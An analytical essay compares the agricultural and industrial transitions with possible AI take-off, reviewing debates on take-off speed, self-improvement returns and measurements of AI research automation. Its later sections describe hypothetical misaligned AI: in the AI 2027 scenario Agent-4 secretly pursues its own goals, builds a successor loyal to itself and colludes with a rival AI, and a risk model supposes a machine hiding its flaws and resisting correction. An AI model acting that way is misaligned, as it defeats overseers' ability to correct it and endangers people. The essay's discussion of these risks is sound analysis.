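Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, made a similar argument in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He thought that people in earlier societies produced and shared goods mainly because of obligations to kin, neighbours, lords or the community, and that markets played only a minor part. A market society, in which people depend on markets for their living, requires labour, land and money to be for sale like anything else. Polanyi called these three "fictitious commodities" because nobody produces them for sale. Labour is what people do with their lives, and land is nature.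 He held that governments had to create such a society deliberately, and that Britain got a competitive labour market only with the Poor Law of 1834, because workers could then no longer count on parish relief.

Polanyi also thought that a society run entirely by markets would destroy itself. If labour is a commodity, its price can fall below what a family needs to live on, and workers cannot wait for wages to recover. So people pushed back with factory laws, trade unions, public health boards, tariffs and central banks. Polanyi called this expansion of markets and the protective reaction to it the *double movement*. He thought the protections made the market system rigid, and that strains built up until the system collapsed in the 1930s, in some countries into fascism.

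Polanyi probably exaggerated how new markets in land and labour were in England. Only 36 per cent of the British workforce was in agriculture by 1801, according to *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009), and historians have found English people buying land and hiring labour centuries earlier. But Allen, an economic historian, agrees with Polanyi that the old poor law kept some men out of the towns by paying them to stay in the countryside. The double movement is less vulnerable to this criticism because it does not depend on a date. It also implies that the end of one social form may be only the first half of a transition, and that what people build in response can take a century and may fail.

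### Who paid

DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, a set of course notes, that people became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal" when they gave up foraging for wheat, rice and maize. From about 5000 BC to AD 1500, better technology increased the population instead of improving lives. A good harvest fed more children, who grew up and divided the land.

Skeletons give some idea of the size of the loss. In 2022 the anthropologist Stephanie Marciniak and her colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights that their DNA would predict. The first farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter, relative to their predicted heights, than earlier foragers were. The difference became smaller and statistically uncertain once the researchers allowed for ancestry, so it is reasonable evidence of worse health but not proof. Heights recovered over the following few thousand years.

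The harms of industrialisation are much better documented, and the best-known losers are the hand-loom weavers. Machines increased demand for their work before ruining them. Factory spinning in the 1780s produced large amounts of cheap yarn that had to be woven, so weavers' earnings rose. For about twenty years from the late 1790s, they earned more than building labourers. Their numbers peaked at nearly 250,000 around 1810 to 1820.

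Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that hand weavers' prosperity destroyed them, because their high wages made even a poor machine worth buying. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed 65. Nobody would have bought it if weavers' wages had been low. But wages had risen, and a factory could run the loom for 12 to 14 hours a day and pay women less to mind it. Inventors then improved power looms, which reached about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and about 200 by 1860.

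Weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, and their jobs disappeared soon afterwards. Diplomatic Courier reports that hundreds of thousands stayed in the trade even as pay fell by more than half, because power looms needed few workers and the economy did not create enough other well-paid jobs until the railways took off in the 1830s. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) notes that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries. The economist David Ricardo had expected machinery to help workers, but according to MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), what happened to the weavers changed his mind.

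Weavers also lost control of their time. Allen estimates that a weaver at home worked five days a week, with Sunday and "Saint Monday" off, and took an hour and a half a day for meals. In a factory, the mill owner decided when work started.

British wages in general did badly, not just weavers'. Allen calculates that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by only 12 per cent. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1780 would have been 75 before the gap began to close. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845.

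His explanation is that new technology made capital scarce. Factories and machines were very profitable, so profits rose from 20 per cent of national income to over 40. Capitalists saved much of this and built more factories. Around the middle of the century the supply of capital caught up with what the technology required, and after that wages rose along with output.

Other economists dispute the figures. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen does, which would make workers the winners. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that workers' earnings bought less than their rising output would suggest, but finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. These findings are compatible because workers spend most of their wages on things they do not make. If cloth gets cheaper and bread does not,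 a mill can pay its weavers the same share of its sales while their families eat no better. In an earlier version, Crafts concluded that anyone who wants an example of labour-saving technology seriously damaging labour's share "must look elsewhere". It is therefore fairly safe to say that living standards lagged behind output, but much less certain that factory owners took the difference.

British wage data also leave out most of the people harmed by industrialization. The mills depended heavily on cotton from the American South. As cotton growing spread, the number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860.

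A change can therefore be a transformation for a society and a catastrophe for many of its members. The weavers' great-grandchildren lived much better than they did, but that didn't help a weaver in 1826, and nobody compensated him. Economists sometimes approve of a change if the winners gain enough to repay the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never repay them. Mechanised weaving probably passes that test. The weavers' losses were not a catastrophe in the sense of a very large loss to humanity, and certainly not an existential one. But a future transition described as merely the end of existing social forms could still take away people's jobs, homes and places among their neighbours, as mechanisation did to weavers.

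### Intelligence as something societies have

Shalizi's comparison of markets to superhuman machines has grown into a theory of AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and elections, all of which let people use information that other people hold. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents.

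A market price is their clearest example. A baker who sees the price of flour rise does not need to know whether the cause was a drought or a strike at the docks. The price compresses all of that into one number, which is useful but leaves a great deal out. A language model similarly compresses an enormous body of text. Someone who uses one to write a job application indirectly draws on thousands of earlier applicants.

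The compression can do harm. Farrell and colleagues say that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the 2008 crash built up. Societies have dealt with such failures by adding institutions, such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banks. People inside and outside the industries fought for these institutions, as Polanyi's double movement would lead one to expect.

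In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi place AI in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago and is still under way. They grant that markets and bureaucracies "devoured older and more intimate forms of social organization" and are often indifferent to what happens to individuals. On this view, AI is more likely to change or replace particular institutions than to end the world.

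*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of combining minds, without any upgrade to the individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let each generation start from what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge outside anyone's head, so a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy.

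They expect the next explosion to be social too, with eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents working together in shifting combinations. Part of their evidence is an earlier study in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view as they work. This behavior emerged even though training rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers strengthened the conversational style, accuracy improved.

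They argue that if intelligence is social, correcting one model at a time will not be enough, and agents will need institutions of their own. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are defined roles, whoever fills them. In the same way, a labour ministry might run an AI that audits companies' hiring algorithms, and courts might run one that checks the government's AI.

This is a good argument that a single godlike machine is not the only possibility, but a weaker one that people will do well. A corporation of thousands of people who disagree with one another can still act as one body towards an outsider, and a model that debates with itself before acting could do the same. Courtroom roles also restrain people partly because a corrupt judge can lose her job or go to prison, and the paper does not explain what would take the place of those penalties for an agent that can copy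 itself.

The two theories also fit together less well than Evans, who co-wrote both, suggests. In 2025 he and his co-authors wrote that large models are not agents and that scaling will not make them agents. A year later he described systems that copy themselves, assign subtasks to the copies and combine the results. If those systems are agents, the comparison with a library catalogue no longer covers the difficult cases.

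### How far the past is a guide

We can infer very little about how dangerous earlier transitions were from the fact that humanity survived them all, because if it had died out, nobody would be here to study the record. Suppose that each of the two great transitions had carried a 50 per cent chance of human extinction. Humanity would have survived both only one time in four, but whenever it did, historians would find the same record that they find now.

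The historical record includes many disasters that left survivors. When British settlers reached Tasmania in 1803, several thousand people lived there by foraging. About thirty years later, after a war with the settlers, colonial officials had captured roughly two hundred of them or persuaded them to surrender, and moved them to a smaller island, where most died. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today, but their ancestors' independent society had ended. To people in London, this was a minor episode in a period of progress.

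Both transitions also left people as the scarce input. Hanson's 2008 article calls human time and attention "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy" and puts wages at about two thirds of all income in rich countries. Engels' pause ended because the new factories needed workers, and extra capital made each worker more productive. If the machines had been able to run without workers, more factories would not have increased demand for people, and the pause might not have ended.

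People also kept making the decisions. Even if nobody really controls a market, as Shalizi could reply, Parliament passed a Factory Act in 1833 with inspectors to enforce it, and workers could strike because the mills stopped without them. The protective half of Polanyi's double movement depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. People would lose that power in a society whose machines did both the work and the governing.

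Finally, earlier transitions gave societies time to adjust. The change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries. The Factory Act came thirty years after Horrocks patented his loom, too late for many weavers but early enough for their children. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would match the 37-fold growth of the twentieth century in about ten weeks. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, however, think that AI will leave society as unrecognisable as the modern world would be to a preindustrial farmer, but that absorbing it will take "years if not decades".

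The standard reply is that every generation thinks its own case is exceptional. Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* points out that machines took over most tasks long ago. An electric alarm wakes us, a machine makes the coffee, and semi-autonomous combines harvest the cereal. People worry that the number of tasks machines can't do is shrinking, and forget how large it used to be. Ricardo came to believe that machinery could hurt workers, and he was right about the weavers, but on average British workers were much better off by 1900.

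Most people who announce the end of an era are wrong, which is a fair warning against overconfidence. But some generations did live through exceptional change, and their experts tended to underestimate it. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx lived through the greatest acceleration in economic history, yet all three expected real wages to stay roughly constant, just before wages more than doubled. The nineteenth century was one of the few since farming began in which a forecaster would have done badly by assuming that nothing fundamental would change.

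## Does the speed of take-off decide the outcome?

How long institutions would have to respond to an AI transition, compared with the time Parliament had with the factories, depends on the speed of *take-off*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. People who expect a fast take-off tend to expect catastrophe, and people who expect a slow one tend to expect institutions to adapt. Neither expectation follows from speed alone, and writers have argued about the other steps in each argument since the 1990s.

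### More's surge

Max More, a philosopher and early transhumanist, was one of Vinge's critics in the 1998 symposium. He was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost automatically and that the world would then change within days or weeks.

A human-level mind that ran very fast would still have to do experiments and wait for the results. A community of ordinary researchers can also get much of the benefit of speed by dividing the work. More pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make themselves smarter, so he saw no reason a machine of the same ability should do better.

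More also argued on economic grounds that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change anything outside its own thoughts. It would mostly have to work at their pace, though it would speed them up a little. As an example, he noted that businesses had used office computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

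In this argument, existing social forms such as contracts, companies and markets slow the machine down, but only as long as it depends on them. More allowed for the possibility that it might not when he made an exception for a world in which advanced nanotechnology and robotics came first.

He also thought that a lone superintelligence would hardly speed up the economy, and that much depended on how many there were. Software is easy to copy, though in 1998 it was natural to imagine one scarce machine. Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI reportedly used as many as 10,000 agents at once for its claimed solution of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

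### One project against the world

Ten years after the symposium, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about take-off on the blog they shared. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected many inventors to improve many technologies over decades, with each technology a starting point for the next. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might overtake everybody else.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of posts, Hanson asks the reader to imagine an investor considering UberTool, a company whose tools help to improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

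Hanson wrote that the closest real case he knew of to a team rapidly improving its own tools was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

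Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, which was improving the engineers' brains. Better tools helped the engineers, but their brains stayed as evolution had made them. Even science and writing, he argued, had changed the course of history while barely changing the brain. A machine that could rewrite its own code would be improving its own ability to make improvements.

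Hanson summarised the claim as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, and said that hardly any AI researcher or growth economist would believe it. Yudkowsky rejected those figures and suggested some years of ordinary progress up to a critical point, then a further improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the machine had nanotechnology. He expected the jump to look fast to people, because a processor that performs two billion operations a second performs about 10^15 in a week and 10^19 in a century. But he said that his argument would still hold if the take-off lasted two years.

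Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Their disagreement was now mainly about secrecy rather than speed, since a two-year take-off could leave a year for a response or none, depending on who knew about it.

They differed most over how far the leader would get ahead. Hanson said that leaks, common standards and trade between competitors keep the gap in an industry small, while it widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if each win makes the next one easier. He thought many societies had stayed competitive after the arrival of farming and industry because knowledge had leaked between them. In early life, by contrast, the winning form had apparently eliminated every other form on Earth.

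In 2011, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a live debate on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first farmers and industrialists had. Hanson argued that they would not. He was on the "slow" side of the best-known debate about take-off, yet his own growth model had the whole economy doubling in weeks, far faster than at any time in history. He expected that growth to be spread across many firms and countries.

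### What does a mind get back from thinking about itself?

A few years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the problem as one of investment. If a mind spends effort on making itself better at improving minds, the course of take-off depends on how much extra ability it gains in return. He returned to his comparison with nuclear fission, in which *k* is the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron, and used *k* to describe three possibilities.

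If *k* is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Yudkowsky illustrates this with returns that grow only as the logarithm of effort. Using natural logarithms, a machine that puts in 1,000 units of work gains about 6.91 units of ability. If it reinvests them, it has 1,006.91 units to work with, but the gain rises to only 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. Then even a machine as clever as von Neumann might not be worth building, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

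If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". No single machine matters much compared with an economy of billions of people, but machines gradually do more of the thinking and growth speeds up for everyone. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the result is an "intelligence explosion". The first machine to cross the threshold rewrites its software, buys or steals more computing power, and gets far ahead before it needs to build a factory.

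Yudkowsky uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction to show how much the delay between steps matters. In 1942, under a stand at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. When *k* reached 1.0006, the number of neutrons began to double every two minutes. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings, and then shut it down. The doubling was that slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. If none had been late and *k* had still been 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds, too short a time for a person to push a rod back in.

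*k* is the same in both cases, so a loop can be self-sustaining and still controllable. Fermi had also calculated in advance roughly when the reaction would start. Yudkowsky observes that nobody understands machine intelligence well enough to make such a calculation.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns are high comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so he argues that intelligence did not become dramatically harder to improve as it increased. This evidence is suggestive, but natural selection works by trying random mutations, and Yudkowsky himself warns against expecting engineers to find the same things difficult.

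He then separates speed from concentration more clearly than he had in 2008. In a *local* take-off, projects keep their methods secret and their designs differ too much to share improvements, so a seven-day lead could become impossible to close. In a *global* one, machines trade improvements with one another and those behind catch up. But he thinks that even a global take-off could leave people out. A new way of thinking can be copied into a machine but not into a brain, so machines would generally do better by investing in one another than in people, who would be like a poor country whose laws keep out foreign capital.

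Yudkowsky does not call either version good or bad. He writes in a footnote that whether it is good for an AI to gain great power depends strictly on the AI's goals.

### How fast is fast?

People still quote the take-off durations from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he calls a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He connects speed with power through the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its owner to dominate the world completely. A lead of a few months is decisive if the whole take-off takes a week, but probably not if it takes thirty years.

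*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people provide all the effort. Once the system contributes, each improvement increases the effort behind the next one. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. The equation usefully separates the two quantities, but nobody can measure either one directly.

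AI Impacts notes that people are generally vague about what would count as take-off. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so even a "slow" take-off would be extremely fast by current standards.

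He expected take-off to be slow in this sense because people can usually build a worse version of something before a good one. A worse version of a very capable AI would be nearly as valuable, so it should transform the economy first. He thought most technologies had followed this pattern, and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception.

Christiano thought the strongest counterexample to a gradual take-off was human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains broadly like ours and almost no technology, yet a modest change produced a species that went to the Moon. But evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science, whereas AI companies try to make every version useful, so Christiano did not expect a long useless stage followed by a sudden jump. Developments since then have supported him on this. Companies are selling language models to millions of people while the models are still plainly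 unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with AI staying unimportant until just before it takes over.

Yudkowsky objected that the economy might not speed up beforehand. He thought growth would most likely stay at around 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died.

If Christiano is right, wage labour, tax systems and parliaments will come under enormous strain while people are still in charge, so social forms will start to fail before any catastrophe. They may instead work perfectly well until the catastrophe itself if Yudkowsky is right, as they might before an asteroid strike. Catastrophe therefore has least to do with the exhaustion of social forms when take-off is very fast.

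Economic output may also be a poor clock. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post, points out that AI could progress steadily and still be too small a part of the economy to show up until late. Suppose that AI contributes 0.1 units to an economy of about 100, and that its contribution grows tenfold every year while the rest stays the same:

| Year | AI | Everything else | Total | Growth in the year |
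|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 450% |

The AI sector grows without a sudden jump. But total output rises by only about a tenth until shortly after year 2, then doubles within a year, so Christiano's test would classify this take-off as fast. Watching the AI sector would have given several years' warning, compared with about one year from watching only total output.

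### How speed is supposed to lead to catastrophe

The argument from a fast take-off to disaster has several steps, and speed does not do the same amount of work in each:

1. The builders make a mistake, and the machine's goals differ from the ones they intended.
2. The machine improves faster than they can examine it. If a safety test takes three months and capability doubles every month, the finished report describes a system one eighth as capable as the one now running.
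3. The builders cannot learn by trial and error, because the failure that reveals the mistake comes from a machine that is already able to resist correction.
4. The project has left its rivals far behind, so nobody outside can stop the machine either.

Speed does not directly affect the first step, although a hurried team may make more mistakes. It matters most to the fourth step. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every 15 years, the leader is about 2 per cent more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times as capable.

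Those ratios hold only if the second project gains nothing from the first. At the 1998 symposium, Sandberg argued that gaps between groups grow when technology changes faster than it spreads, but he also mentioned forces that narrow the gaps, such as trade and published research. If enough information leaked, several projects could stay close together even when progress was fast. That would weaken step 4, though a group of machines that all had bad goals would still be dangerous.

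A slow take-off is supposed to preserve institutions by giving them time to correct mistakes over several rounds. In each round, an early system does limited harm, journalists and courts find out why, legislators change the rules, and engineers build the next version differently. If a round takes three years, a thirty-year take-off has room for ten, while a two-year take-off ends before the first is complete. Polanyi's double movement worked in much this way.

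A simple formula shows when the extra rounds help. Let *p* be the chance that the machine starts with a dangerous flaw, *c* the chance that any one round of correction finds and fixes it, and *n* the number of rounds before it is too late. The risk is

p(1 − c)^n

If *p* and *c* are both one half, the risk is 50 per cent with no rounds and about 6 per cent with three. But if *p* is 1 per cent, the risk is low even in a very fast take-off. If *c* is zero, because the machine hides the flaw or its owners profit from ignoring it, the risk stays at *p* no matter how many rounds there are. In practice, *c* might also fall over time, since a more capable machine could hide its flaws better.

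### Would the loop run out of improvements?

In an early case against the explosion, Hanson argued at the 1998 symposium that improvements get harder because people normally do the easiest ones first. Teachers start with the most valuable ideas, so later years of schooling add less. Computers had made chip designers much more capable for decades without speeding up progress in chips, because the designs had become harder too. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer who repeatedly makes herself 1 per cent smarter. Her intelligence would become infinite in a finite time if the task stayed equally hard, because she would finish each round sooner than the last.

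The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires rapid growth over many generations of machines. He considers this a strong claim that needs strong evidence, and says that research generally gets harder as it advances. Economists have estimated that by the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If one part of a process cannot be sped up, improving the other parts helps less and less.

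Falling returns slow the loop, but they stop it from accelerating only if they fall fast enough. Suppose that doubling an AI's capability doubles the speed of its research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, the next takes 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows. For chips, the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over some twenty doublings, so each was only about 15 per cent harder than the last. At that rate, the second doubling would take about 7 months and the third about 4. The times would keep shrinking until they reached a floor of the sort Ord describes.

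So the chip figures are compatible with an explosion, even though they seem like a reason to expect a fizzle. But the supposition may well be false, because doubling capability on a test might not double the amount of research, and researchers also need computers for their experiments. If a company could make a thousand copies of its best researcher, they would all have to share the chips it already had.

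In the 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky had also argued over whether returns fall near the human level. Yudkowsky thought they did not, because human thinking has many visible flaws that a designer could correct. He estimated that scientists devote less than a thousandth of their thinking to their key insights, and the rest to things such as dead ends and silly ideas. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He was right that seeing a fault doesn't mean knowing how to fix it. But Yudkowsky needed only the weaker claim that human ability is not a natural limit, and machines had already exceeded it in chess.

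Another objection is that even rapid progress in laboratories would not quickly change the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

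"AI as Normal Technology" describes a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its maker's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious. The paper argues that the economy would change as much as it did in the industrial revolution, but over decades, and that many people's jobs would become supervising AI. This is the kind of change More called a surge, and the paper supports it with better evidence than he did.

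The best reply is that an AI company can skip most of these delays when it uses its own models. A hospital may need years to approve a model, but the company's researchers can use it as soon as it is ready. The self-improvement loop could therefore run quickly inside a few buildings while the rest of the economy looked almost normal. Slow adoption might even make the eventual change more abrupt. If regulations kept AI out of most industries while it continued to improve, people would have less practice with weaker systems before they had to deal with a very strong one.

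Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ability alone is not power, because a machine needs access to money, equipment and networks before it can do much damage. Safety therefore depends heavily on controlling that access, but AI companies have commercial reasons to give their own agents broad access.

### A sceptic in October 2026

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman disputes that the self-improvement loop exists yet. He grants that some AI systems improve parts of themselves, but thinks none of them comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, though people had designed how it learned. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own programming tools and tests the result. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on.

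He compares the problem to making a living cell from chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the components but cannot get them to keep one another going, and reactions that work separately may interfere when combined. He thinks a machine that constantly improved its own ability to improve would be much harder to create than a cell, since nothing of the kind has ever existed.

The comparison is a good warning against counting components, but the two cases have importantly different starting points. The chemists have no working cell to start from except those nature made. AI companies already have a working loop in which people use AI to build better AI, and they can automate the human steps one at a time while it keeps running. Growth can also speed up long before the last human step is automated.

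Klainerman also points out that present systems optimise for goals that people supply, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. He asks what goal of this sort would have led to calculus or general relativity, and he expects major advances in AI that need new concepts to remain human work for the foreseeable future. If he is right, the loop will stop when it exhausts the existing concepts and resume only when people supply new ones. Nobody knows whether superintelligence requires new concepts, so it is unclear how far the loop would get before stopping. Much recent progress has come from larger models and more training rather than a new theory of the mind.

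He wrote the paper the month OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, and he accepts that many of the claimed results are correct. But he denies that proving even very hard theorems shows an ability to invent the frameworks that make theorems worth proving. A few years earlier, a sceptic could also have doubted the proofs, so his position is narrower than it would have been then.

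### What the measurements show

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". The available measurements do not yet confirm this, though they show very rapid progress.

METR's usual time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

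A system that succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks may be far less useful on a messy project where nobody can easily check the answer. A faster trend also doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development, because AI companies spent far more on chips and staff in those years, and that alone could have produced the same acceleration.

Anthropic has tried to measure the feedback more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that its AI model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude was still under human supervision when it led this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

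The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the 26 per cent were a share of total research time and Claude did that work instantly. The other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. By the same arithmetic, machines would have to take over half the work to double the pace and nine tenths to raise it tenfold. The work left to humans is the bottleneck Thorstad describes. The speed-up could therefore stay small for a long time and then grow quickly as the last human tasks disappeared, so a modest speed-up today is weak evidence against a large one later.

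By mid-2028, AI could automate months-long research projects, according to tentative extrapolations in a paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on in September 2026. This depends heavily on how fast the length of tasks AI can complete grows. If that length was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach about 1,700 hours by June 2028, or ten months of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, as it did on average from 2019, it would reach about 230 hours, or six weeks.

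### Fast or slow, and good or bad

Speed and outcome can combine in four ways, and people have written a detailed scenario for each. The two fast scenarios both come from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025). It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until, in the autumn of 2027, they make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. The company then finds evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is secretly working towards its own goals, and somebody leaks this to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

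From there the story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears that China will catch up. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and around 2030 the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older systems whose reasoning people can read. It then builds a superintelligence that does what it is told, and most people end up prosperous and without jobs.

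Disaster could also come without a sudden take-off, through *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

| Take-off | Catastrophe | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | *AI 2027*, race ending: machines with their own goals take over and kill nearly everyone | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: superintelligence obeys its owners, and most people no longer need to work |
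| Slow | Gradual disempowerment: people lose their influence bit by bit, with no single moment of takeover | *AI as Normal Technology*: work and institutions change over decades, and people stay in control |

The table cannot show which outcomes are likely, and a detailed scenario is not more probable for being detailed. But all four scenarios are coherent, so speed alone is not enough to predict the outcome. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same technology and history up to the committee's decision. They differ in whether people discover the AI's goals in time and are willing to act on what they learn.

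The forecast also gives rates that readers can check. In it, AI makes the company's algorithmic progress about 50 per cent faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Anthropic's finding is consistent with the first figure, but the second would look too high if the next few months were like the last few. That would be stronger evidence against the story's dates than against its mechanism.

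Delay improves safety when a project uses the time to examine its systems, as the committee does in the slowdown ending. But a company with a three-month lead can test for at most three months without losing it, unless its rivals agree to wait too. A slower take-off would not remove that pressure, and it might add competitors by giving smaller firms and poorer countries time to catch up.

Extra time also doesn't settle who gives the machines their orders. In the slowdown ending, the engineers solve the problem of goals, and a handful of executives and officials then control an obedient superintelligence that no army or electorate could resist. The result is pleasant because they choose to share the proceeds. If this group had taken thirty years to gain that control, voters and courts would have had more chances to take away some of its power, but they would have had to act while the group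 still needed other people's work.

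## Which social forms depend on human work?

Voters and courts have been able to restrain powerful people partly because powerful people needed others to work for them. Several institutions depend on this need, some much more directly than others.

Wage labour is the clearest case. An employer hires someone when the work brings in at least as much as it costs. If a machine did the same work for far less, employers would stop offering wages that people could live on, and wage labour would end without anyone abolishing it. That would be exhaustion in the strict sense, since workers and governments might still want the jobs.

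Income tax depends on wages. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue, mostly from earnings. A government could tax profits, land or computing power instead, but it would have to replace most of its revenue while the old source was shrinking. Companies can also move profits abroad more easily than workers can move their jobs.

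Social insurance funded from wages works only if enough people have jobs. Suppose that unemployment benefit is half the average wage and that workers pay for it out of their wages. If 5 per cent of the workforce is unemployed, each worker has to contribute 2.6 per cent of their pay. If half is unemployed, each has to contribute 50 per cent. If three quarters is unemployed, the required contribution is 150 per cent, which is more than workers earn.

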